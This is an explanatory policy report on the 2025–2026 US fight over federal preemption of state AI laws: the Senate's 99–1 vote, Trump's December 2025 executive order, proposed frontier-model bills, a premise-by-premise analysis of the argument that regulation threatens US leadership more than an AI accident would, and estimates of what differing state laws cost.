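# The argument that regulation, not an AI disaster, is the main threat to US leadership in AI

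## The dispute and the fights over state AI laws, 2025–2026

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety. States have passed their own laws instead, and since 2025 federal politicians have argued about whether to stop them. Much of that argument is about China. American companies lead the world in AI, Chinese companies are not far behind, and hardly anyone in either party wants the United States to lose its lead. People disagree about which is more likely to end that lead, a serious accident with an American AI system or the laws meant to prevent one.

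Many advocates of AI safety make the disaster argument, which holds that a serious AI accident in the United States would damage its leadership more than sensible safety rules would. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, a commentary published on 10 March 2025 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, bases this claim on the history of nuclear power. In the early 1970s, more than half of Americans supported building more nuclear power. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and by 1984 nearly two-thirds opposed expansion. CNAS cites a statistical analysis that associates the accident with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. After the deadlier Chernobyl accident of 1986, countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants. After Fukushima in 2011, Japan halted its plans for new reactors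 and Germany shut down all 17 of its existing ones. CNAS argues that a single large AI disaster, in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or biotechnology, could turn the public against AI in the same way and leave the United States behind its competitors. It therefore objected to reported plans to dismantle the government's AI Safety Institute. But it also warned against letting speculative fears lead to heavy-handed rules that would cripple American developers, so its version of the argument does not support regulation in general.

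Supporters of fast development reply that regulation is the larger danger, because it slows American firms more than any plausible accident would, while Chinese firms move on. President Trump made the complaint about regulation official in his executive order of 11 December 2025, published by the White House as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that to win the race, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", and that the states were getting in the way. At the signing, he said that developers who needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states" could forget it, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*. The order does not mention accidents; that comparison comes from the wider debate. Some who make the argument are accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible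 with few legal limits. Others would reject the label, including members of Congress who want federal safety rules and object only to fifty different sets of state rules.

### What preemption and a moratorium do

American states can pass laws to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents without federal permission, and they have used this power to regulate AI much as they regulate insurance or cars. Under the Constitution, however, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Overriding state law in this way is called preemption. Congress can preempt expressly, with a clause that lists what states may not do. Courts can also infer preemption when a state law obstructs a federal scheme or when federal law already occupies the whole field. Federal agencies can preempt state laws only with authority from Congress. A president acting alone can direct agencies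 but cannot repeal a state law.

The Constitution also bars states from placing undue burdens on interstate commerce, which gives federal lawyers a ground for suing even where Congress has passed no AI statute. The federal government may not "commandeer" the states by ordering their legislatures or officials to carry out federal policy. It can, within limits, attach conditions to federal money, which is why grants for rural internet connections have repeatedly become part of the dispute over state AI laws.

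A preemption law can set a ceiling, a federal rule that states may not exceed, or a floor, a federal minimum that lets stricter state laws stand. The moratorium that Congress debated in 2025 would instead have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for a fixed number of years, with no federal rules to replace them. Its supporters wanted to end the "patchwork," their term for many state laws on one subject with different definitions, duties and deadlines.

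### The moratorium and the defense bill

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's "big, beautiful" budget bill, so the members' votes are poor evidence of what they thought about AI. On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, released its own version, which tied a ten-year pause to $500 million of new broadband money. Duffy notes in *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* that states could not have enforced many existing laws, including those on sexually explicit and political deepfakes.

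Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium their top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strike AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it. Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy.

Republican senators had several reasons to resist the moratorium on state AI laws. The Markup (2025) lists fears about deepfake impersonation, jobs and the rights of state governments. Axios (2025) adds that the broadband grants were popular and that some senators thought their own states had good AI laws. Marsha Blackburn was in that last position, since Tennessee might have had to stop enforcing its laws on AI deepfakes and on AI in education (Route Fifty, *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment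 removing state AI moratorium*, 2025).

Blackburn first agreed with Cruz on a five-year pause with exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. Andrews, then a staff writer at the privacy association IAPP, describes real momentum behind the deal. Then Blackburn backed out during the all-night voting session and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, on an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on 1 July 2025.

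People still cite the 99–1 vote in the debate, but it probably makes the Senate look more united than it was. A shorter moratorium was still possible that same weekend, and some senators who voted to strike the moratorium did not want to leave AI to the states permanently. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell looked ahead to a federal framework that would speed up American leadership. Meanwhile, the states kept legislating. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more on the way.

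Late in the year, the White House tried again to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defense policy bill, which attracts unrelated riders because Congress treats it as must-pass. Congress left preemption out despite heavy pressure from Trump, his staff and the technology industry. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser and a leading voice of the populist right, told Axios that Sacks had "face-planted twice" on must-pass legislation and was now misleading the president.

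### The executive order of December 2025

When Congress would not act, Trump issued an executive order on 11 December. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The task force could argue that a law burdens interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal regulations, or challenge it on any other ground the attorney general finds. The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. Trump singled out one in advance, a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force AI models to produce false results.

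A state on the list becomes ineligible, as far as federal law allows, for "non-deployment" money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program, a $42.5 billion fund for extending high-speed internet. The order also told other agencies to review their discretionary grants and decide whether they could require a state either to pass no conflicting AI law or to agree in writing not to enforce an existing one while the grant lasted.

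The order also gave tasks to two independent regulators. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its long-standing ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs". Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would spare state laws on child safety, on data centers and on a state's own purchase and use of AI. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* that these exemptions apply to the draft bill, and that the order contains no explicit promise that the task force will leave a child-safety law alone.

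The order divided Republicans much as the moratorium had. Populists in Trump's movement pitched two alternative drafts to the White House in the week of the signing, without success, and some Republican governors thought the approach was too broad and a giveaway to AI companies. Klapper and colleagues expected both Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning states to resist. The most persistent legal opponent has been the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group. Its president, Alan Butler, argues that no president can eliminate state laws by order.

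A year on, the courts had not settled the question. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's law, but Governor Jared Polis signed a milder, notice-based replacement on 14 May 2026, before any judge had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The FTC's statement was due in March 2026, but the commissioners did not vote until 1 July, when they agreed 2 to 0 to ask for comments on a proposed text. Under that text, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

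### The framework of March 2026 and the June draft

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework that the order had called for, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Kim (2026), in *The White House has a plan for AI regulation*, lists the framework's main areas: children, communities, intellectual property, free speech, American dominance in AI, and the workforce. The framework has no separate heading for catastrophic accidents.

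On 4 June 2026, two members of the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with two more members from each party. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use and deploy them. Unlike the moratorium, it would have replaced the preempted state laws with federal duties. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks for their frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The frameworks would have covered the risk of a catastrophe, defined as death or injury to more than 50 people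 or more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could have cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

The trade did not satisfy the safety groups. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that California, New York and Illinois had enacted their own frontier-model laws. Trahan's office said the draft would have "federalized" all three. State attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the federal version. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing minimum standards into a federal maximum. His group ran advertisements against the idea in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it gave too little protection to justify overriding the states.

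On 23 July the sponsors offered a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) presents as a way to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork. It would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would have left in place laws for deployers and users, protections for minors and laws of general application. In just over a year, the proposed preemption had shrunk from ten years of non-enforcement across most AI law to these three topics. Even so, the House did not vote on the bill. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found on 17 September that 11 AI bills had come out of committee and none had reached the floor.

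### Where things stood in December 2026

By then a run of accidents with American AI systems had changed the politics, and the White House responded with a voluntary pact. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes it as industry self-regulation. The companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, with outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

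At a White House meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to their first deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They would form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The accord does not change state laws, though it refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

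The midterm elections of 3 November fell between the signing and that meeting, and Democrats won both houses of Congress. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) writes that AI does not seem to have decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, but he thinks the result makes strong AI legislation much more likely. Trahan (2026) goes further in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, arguing that voters backed guardrails and that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them.

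She had already published a revised version of her own bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 19 November. It replaces the ban on new state obligations with what she calls floor preemption, which would override state laws weaker than the bill but leave more protective ones in place. Obernolte, who led the original bill with her, has not signed on to the new version, although the two are still talking.

Two more proposals appeared at the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Trahan's is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE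 AI Act, a House discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. None of the three would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim calls a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

The shift is mostly among Democrats. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah, and the other two bills have none. Trump also keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. The morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might finish with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Even then, overriding a veto would take 11 Republican votes in the Senate and 29 in the House if every member voted.

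## The reply, premise by premise

Hardly anyone who makes the reply sets it out as an argument. It turns up in television interviews, posts on X and opening statements, usually a step or two at a time. Assembled from those pieces, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The American lead over China is short, so months matter.
2. The rules at issue cost American firms months.
3. Chinese firms do not bear those costs.
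4. A plausible AI accident would cost the United States less than the rules would, or is very unlikely.
5. The rules would not prevent much of the harm anyway.

Therefore regulation is the greater threat to American leadership.

### Who asserts which premise

David Sacks has come closest to making the whole argument. He is a technology investor who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. In June 2026 he put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. A lead that short is worth great sacrifices to protect only if a country that loses it cannot easily win it back. Sacks argued this on The Hugh Hewitt Show, saying that the technology with the most apps and developers locks its users in, so a country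 that falls behind struggles to catch up.

Sacks' own evidence is mixed on this point. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which took first place on a website-coding leaderboard. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports that Sacks called this concerning and wrote "This is how you lose the AI race". But Kimi K3 also shows that a lab can catch up from behind, at least in model quality. And during the moratorium fight of 2025, according to KION, Sacks put China only three to six months behind. So by his own estimates, the US lead grew over a year in which states kept passing AI laws. It might have grown faster without those laws, but his figures do not show that regulation shrank it.

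The other speakers are vaguer about the lead. Trump says that the United States is ahead of everyone, and *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) quotes his September remark that "whoever wins AI wins". Cruz, in *Will AI’s Future be American?*, points to a Chinese plan to embed AI in 90 percent of the country's economy. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, describes the race as "just getting underway" in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025). That would leave more time to recover from a slow start than Sacks allows.

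All of them agree that the rules slow American firms. At Davos, Sacks worried about "1,200 different AI laws in the states" (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). Vance went further and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). But none of them estimates the delay in months. The closest figure comes from a federal testing plan that Trump shelved in May 2026, which would have let companies submit models up to 90 days before release. A full 90-day delay would use up between a third and a half of a lead of six to nine months. The actual delay would depend on what companies would otherwise have done in those 90 days, since they already test their models before release.

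Only Sacks states outright that China escapes the burden. He wrote in August 2026 that a regulatory agency for AI would handicap the United States against a China that "will not adopt the same constraints" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Kahn objects that some Chinese rules, such as those on labeling AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones. That weakens the premise as a claim about regulation in general, though labeling rules are very different from the pre-release testing that Sacks had in mind.

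The speakers comment on accidents but give no estimates. Sacks sees "very little evidence" of imminent catastrophe, and Trump says the critics are "bringing up things that won't happen". The computer scientist Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, regretted the moratorium's defeat in a letter to his readers. Ng (2025) says in *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation* that the "critical harms" a New York bill was meant to prevent are theoretical.

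The claim that rules would prevent little comes in two forms. Ng thinks some of the proposed rules would not work because they hold the maker of a general tool responsible for what other people do with it, and that complying with them would amount to "safety theater". Cruz and Thierer think the rules are redundant. Thierer's *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"*, from May 2025, lists existing remedies that include civil rights law, product recalls, and the law on defective products and deceptive business practices. Most of these apply after someone has been hurt, which makes them a reasonable answer to worries about a biased hiring tool but a weaker one to worries about an accident too large for anyone to pay for.

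The table sorts what each speaker has said, and some of the "hinted" entries are judgment calls. Matt Perault, writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (2025) that users will turn to foreign products if state laws hamper American developers.

| Speaker | The lead is short | Rules slow US firms | China escapes the cost | An accident is unlikely or cheap | Rules prevent little |
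|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Unsaid |
| Trump | Unsaid | Stated | Hinted | Stated | Unsaid |
| Vance | Unsaid | Stated | Unsaid | Hinted | Hinted |
| Cruz | Hinted | Stated | Unsaid | Hinted | Stated |
| Thierer | Hinted | Stated | Unsaid | Hinted | Stated |
| Perault | Hinted | Stated | Hinted | Unsaid | Hinted |
| Ng | Unsaid | Stated | Unsaid | Stated | Stated |

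Nobody states all five premises, and Ng's letter does not mention China. He argues that the rules are bad policy regardless of which country is ahead.

The gaps matter because the last two premises support different conclusions. If a rule would prevent nothing, it is not worth adopting, however terrible an accident would be. But that alone does not make regulation the greater threat. If a useless rule would shorten the US lead by a month and an accident would shorten it by two years, the accident is still the bigger danger. To show that regulation is the main threat, the reply also needs the premise that accidents are unlikely or would do little damage to that lead compared with the rules. Its supporters have argued for this premise least.

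### Permissionless innovation

Supporters of the reply often appeal to what they call permissionless innovation, the doctrine that developers may build and release a new product without asking anyone first, and that courts and regulators deal with harms as they appear. The rival principle, precaution, requires a developer to show that a product is safe before selling it. Thierer calls the American approach "try-first" and the European one "regulate-first", and complains that precaution treats entrepreneurs as guilty until proven innocent.

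Thierer's main evidence is the internet. He told Congress that both parties let digital technology be "born free" in the 1990s, and that American companies went on to lead almost every part of the industry. By 2022 the digital economy accounted for more than $4 trillion of gross output and 8.9 million jobs. Thierer also cites two earlier moratoria as models for AI: a 1998 law that stopped states from levying discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce, and a 2004 law that held back regulation of commercial human spaceflight. Sacks likewise writes that permissionless innovation "is how America won the internet".

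The internet's history shows that light regulation and American leadership can go together. It is weaker evidence that light regulation caused that leadership, since the United States also had deep capital markets and a huge domestic market. Light regulation also works best where mistakes are small enough to correct afterwards, and advocates of AI safety doubt that this is true of the most capable models.

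R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed Vance's speech at the Paris summit in February 2025 as a statement of the doctrine. Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". According to Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, Vance also said he did not mean that all concerns about safety "go out the window", a qualification that admirers and critics tend to leave out.

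### Three versions of the reply

People who make the reply object to different things, and at least three positions are in circulation.

Supporters of the mildest version object to differing state laws but would accept a single federal one. Perault notes that Texas and California did not set policy for the space race, and wants Congress to legislate on the design, construction and performance of AI models. In September 2025, Thierer asked Congress to preempt state rules on frontier models and leave their safety to a testing center in the Commerce Department. He was also open to new federal transparency requirements or "tailored liability rules". Sacks has used this version too, complaining of "50 different states running in 50 different directions" in an interview quoted in Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025).

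A stronger version opposes pre-release approval by any government but accepts rules aimed at particular harms. Sacks usually takes this position on frontier models. He warns against an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs, but promises to address risks "in a targeted way". Axios reads his July post as an answer to Anthropic's June proposal that the government be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Ng's position is close to this one. He would ban non-consensual deepfake pornography and misleading marketing, and wants the law to regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology.

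The strongest version opposes nearly all rules written specifically for AI. Cruz comes nearest to this position, arguing that existing criminal, contract, child-safety and consumer law already governs AI, which makes state AI laws "needlessly duplicative and punitive". The same reasoning would count against a federal AI law. His own bill, the SANDBOX Act, would let companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations that hinder them. But his opening statement, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*, also calls for action against AI-enabled scams and says companies with waivers must mitigate risks to health and consumers.

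These positions overlap, sometimes within a single document. Perault asks for federal law on how companies design and build models, but ends by urging lawmakers to regulate the use of AI "rather than its development". A reader could take that as support for substantial federal law or for almost none.

### A single strict federal law

One way to tell the versions of the argument apart is to imagine that Congress passes a single demanding law on frontier models, with mandatory safety testing and heavy fines, that overrides every state law on the subject. Anyone who objected only to the patchwork of state laws would have to accept this law or admit that their real objection was to strictness. Opponents of pre-release approval could object if companies had to wait for a regulator's clearance, but they would have much less reason to oppose a law that relied on audits, incident reports and liability.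 Someone who rejects AI-specific rules in general would oppose the law in either form.

Thierer objects to more than the patchwork. His usual cautionary example, the European Union's AI Act, is a single law for 27 countries, so differing rules cannot be his main objection to it. He dislikes Europe's approach because it is precautionary and detailed, and he would presumably dislike an American copy for the same reasons.

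None of the three current proposals in Congress fits the imagined case, because all of them leave stricter state laws in place. Supporters of a single rulebook could object for that reason alone, and opponents of pre-release approval would have another reason to object to Schiff's MONITOR Act.

A better test came in May 2026, when Trump was about to sign an order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies before release. The scheme was federal, so it would not have added to the patchwork, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg still lobbied against it, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Trump put off the signing because he thought the order might get in the way of the US lead over China. Sacks reportedly feared that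 voluntary vetting would act as a licensing regime in practice and that a later administration could make it mandatory.

So Sacks's objection would still apply without the patchwork, but not to every federal scheme. In early June Trump signed a revised order with a voluntary framework for sharing models before release, and Sacks praised the order because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing scheme, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

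Later that month, the White House itself asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, after a similar directive had forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Sacks responded that the country would depart from Trump's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The delays came from federal officials acting without any AI safety statute, so preempting state laws would not have stopped them.

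### The charge of regulatory capture

Supporters of the reply also argue that when a large AI company asks for rules, it is seeking ones that it can afford and its rivals cannot. They call this regulatory capture, a term that usually means an industry gaining control of the agency that is supposed to police it. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that in October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Vance had made a more general version of the point in Paris, where he said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whom it would benefit.

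The mechanism is plausible because much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it burdens a small company more than a large one. Perault observes that big platforms may have hundreds of lawyers, while some startups have none working full-time and must take engineers off the product whenever a new law requires changes. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* applies this to mandatory testing, which it says only wealthy companies could afford. It adds that restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would push businesses to buy access to models from a company like Anthropic.

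Dario Amodei answered on 15 August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker and Sacks had criticized him on a podcast. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed to SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported, which he said exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He said Anthropic had objected to the lower threshold in SB 1047, an earlier California bill. The federal testing he favors would also be more rigorous for frontier models than for less advanced ones.

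He did concede that AI tends to concentrate power. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that he attributed this to scaling laws rather than regulation. Scaling laws are the observed pattern that models improve as developers spend more resources on them. In his view, open-weight models only shift power toward whoever has the most chips.

The exemptions are a good answer to the complaint about affordability, because a startup that falls outside a law does not need lawyers to comply with it. They are a less complete answer on open-weight models, since an exempt startup may build its product on a model whose maker the law covers. Amodei wants rules that "leave room" for open-weight models while addressing their specific risks. Whether small firms would suffer depends on what those rules require.

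But the frontier companies hold the American lead. If the rules he supports slow them down, as he says, he has granted much of the premise that regulation slows the United States down. He would have to defend the rules by arguing that the delay is small, that China would slow down too, or that the safety is worth the delay.

Sacks has the opposite problem. If Anthropic wants strict rules because it can easily comply with them, those rules will not slow it much, and the lead at the frontier is fairly safe from them. He can still argue, as Perault does, that today's startups will become the leading companies and that a country which holds them back will fall behind later. But that harm would take years, which fits poorly with the claim that every month counts.

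### The speakers' financial interests

People on both sides stand to gain from the policies they recommend. Sacks was still a partner at the investment firm Craft Ventures while he served as AI czar, according to Bloomberg's *White House AI Czar Defends Trump Approach to China* (2025). Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, which Perault says state laws would hurt most. Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied against testing that could have applied to the advanced models their own companies develop. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, so its shareholders could gain a great deal from rules that held back its competitors.

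None of this settles whether a premise is true. An investor in startups has a motive to exaggerate compliance costs but also sees them firsthand, and an AI company knows more than most outsiders about what its models can do. Interests also don't predict positions very well. Musk helped stop a voluntary testing scheme in May, and in September he joined Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in supporting a coordinated slowdown of the whole industry.

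## What differing state laws cost

The politicians who complain about the patchwork of state laws have not estimated how many months it delays American AI companies. Business groups and think tanks have estimated the losses in jobs and dollars, and their figures circulate widely. The word "patchwork" covers three different burdens, and it helps to separate them before testing those figures.

Differing state laws can make a company meet much the same duty several times. In a January 2026 commentary for Fortune, James Richardson and Eric Tanenblatt of the law firm Dentons give the example of a hiring tool. California requires four years of records and testing for bias, Colorado's law called for an impact assessment, and New York City requires an independent bias audit. One tool can satisfy all three, but a company has to do separate paperwork for each.

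State laws conflict when no single product can satisfy all of them. If one state made employers keep applicants' data for four years and another made them delete it after one, a company would have to build two versions of its product or leave one of the states. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, warns in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) of tools that employees in two states could not lawfully use together. But neither CCIA nor the Fortune commentary names two enacted state laws that one product could not obey.

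Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argue that the most restrictive state effectively sets the rules for any business that operates nationwide.

A single federal law would end duplication and conflict, however strict it was, but it would reduce the cost of strictness only if its rules were milder than the strictest state's. These three costs also partly replace one another. A company that builds one product to the strictest standard avoids the expense of building several, so adding up all three costs in full counts some of the burden twice.

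### Bills and enacted laws

Sacks's figure of "1,200 different AI laws in the states" is close to the number of bills introduced, not the number enacted. The Fortune commentary counts more than 1,200 AI bills introduced in 2025, of which at least 145 became law. CCIA, with data only through July of that year, found that 131 of 1,134 bills, about 12 percent, had become law. New York's legislators had introduced 131 bills and passed five, while those in Massachusetts had introduced 54 and passed none.

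Most of the laws that did pass seem to have little to do with AI developers. Common Sense Institute (2025), a free-enterprise research group in Colorado, reports that more than 40 states have AI laws on particular subjects such as deepfakes, illicit images or music copyright. A deepfake law mainly restricts the person who makes or spreads the image. The institute counted only four states with a broader framework law (Colorado, California, Utah and Texas), and it describes the Texas law as dealing with AI in state agencies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which do bind frontier developers, came after that count. A company that trains AI models still has to pay someone to read the bills, but it has to follow far fewer state laws than have passed.

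### Colorado's law

Most of the cost estimates start from Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, the first broad state law on AI, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, defined as those that make or heavily influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and schooling. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law presumed they had done so if they gave customers enough documentation to assess the system, published a summary of their high-risk products and reported discrimination risks to the attorney general within 90 days.

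Deployers, the businesses that use such systems, had more duties. They needed a risk management program, an impact assessment and a yearly review of each system. They had to tell people when AI would be a substantial factor in a decision about them, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review if feasible. Companies had a defense in court if they followed a recognized national or international risk framework and took steps to find and fix violations. This would have spared some of them duplicate work.

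In his signing statement, quoted by Pluribus News, Polis was already worried about a "complex compliance regime" and called for federal rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Workday, which sells finance and human resources software, congratulated him and hoped other states would align with Colorado.

The duties in Colorado's AI law were due to begin on 1 February 2026. A bill to revise them failed in the spring of 2025. Lawmakers returned in August for a six-day special session, where they put off the changes until 2026 and moved the start date to 30 June (Colorado Sun, 2025). Then xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined the case on its side. On 27 April 2026, a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law, although no judge had yet decided whether it was constitutional (McDermott, *Colorado AI law in flux*, 2026). Lawmakers introduced a replacement four days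 later. It passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

The original duties never applied to anyone, so every estimate of what they would have cost in operation is a forecast. The state's indecision did cost money for companies that prepared for February, then for June, and then for a different law, but the well-known estimates don't include that cost.

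The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, and the legislature budgeted for an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee to enforce it in the first year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay the law. It has no general duty of care and does not require impact assessments, which removes one of the three items in the Fortune commentary's hiring example. Developers must document the purpose and failings only of tools they sell or set up for consequential decisions. Deployers must give notice, explain a bad outcome within 30 days, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. A lender or school that already sends suitable notices under federal law does not have to send a second set. The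 law does not cover general chatbots if nobody markets them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way.

The new law is tougher in one respect, since it drops the old exemption for small businesses that deploy AI (Alston & Bird, 2026).

Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first one "was pretty aggressive". Opponents of preemption can cite Colorado as a state that fixed its own mistake, though supporters can answer that it did so while the federal government was opposing it in court.

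### The estimates of jobs and output

The most quoted national figures come from Crenshaw and Richards, who built on Common Sense Institute's study of Colorado. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, made an estimate for the state, and CCIA calculated what the federal budget would gain from preemption. Each of these estimates depends most on an input that the researchers assumed.

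| Source | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Institute | Colorado loses about 40,000 jobs and $7 billion of output in 2030 | Production costs rise 1 percent in six industries |
| Crenshaw and Richards | The US loses up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030 | Colorado's law applies nationwide and lowers productivity 1 percent |
| James Madison Institute | Florida loses $38 billion of output and 54,000 jobs a year for a decade | Businesses become 1 percent less efficient, and workers, above all high earners, become less productive |
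| CCIA | The federal government gains $600 billion through 2035 | Preemption raises contractors' use of AI by 20 percent and accounts for all of AI's forecast boost to GDP |

Common Sense Institute says it chose 1 percent partly because data were scarce and partly to show the effect of even a small cost. The $7 billion is total output, which includes intermediate goods; the loss of GDP is a little over $4 billion. The institute also applied the full 1 percent to finance and insurance, which account for nearly a third of the estimated job losses. But the 2024 law treated banks and insurers as compliant if they were already subject to suitable rules on their use of AI.

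The same study's separate estimate for AI developers and the technology sector depends heavily on the modeler's choices. Based on research on venture capital after Europe's privacy law took effect, the institute cut the growth of startup investment by about 40 percent and estimated a loss of 764 jobs. It then cut the technology sector's whole contribution to the state's growth by 40 percent and estimated a loss of 30,359 jobs.

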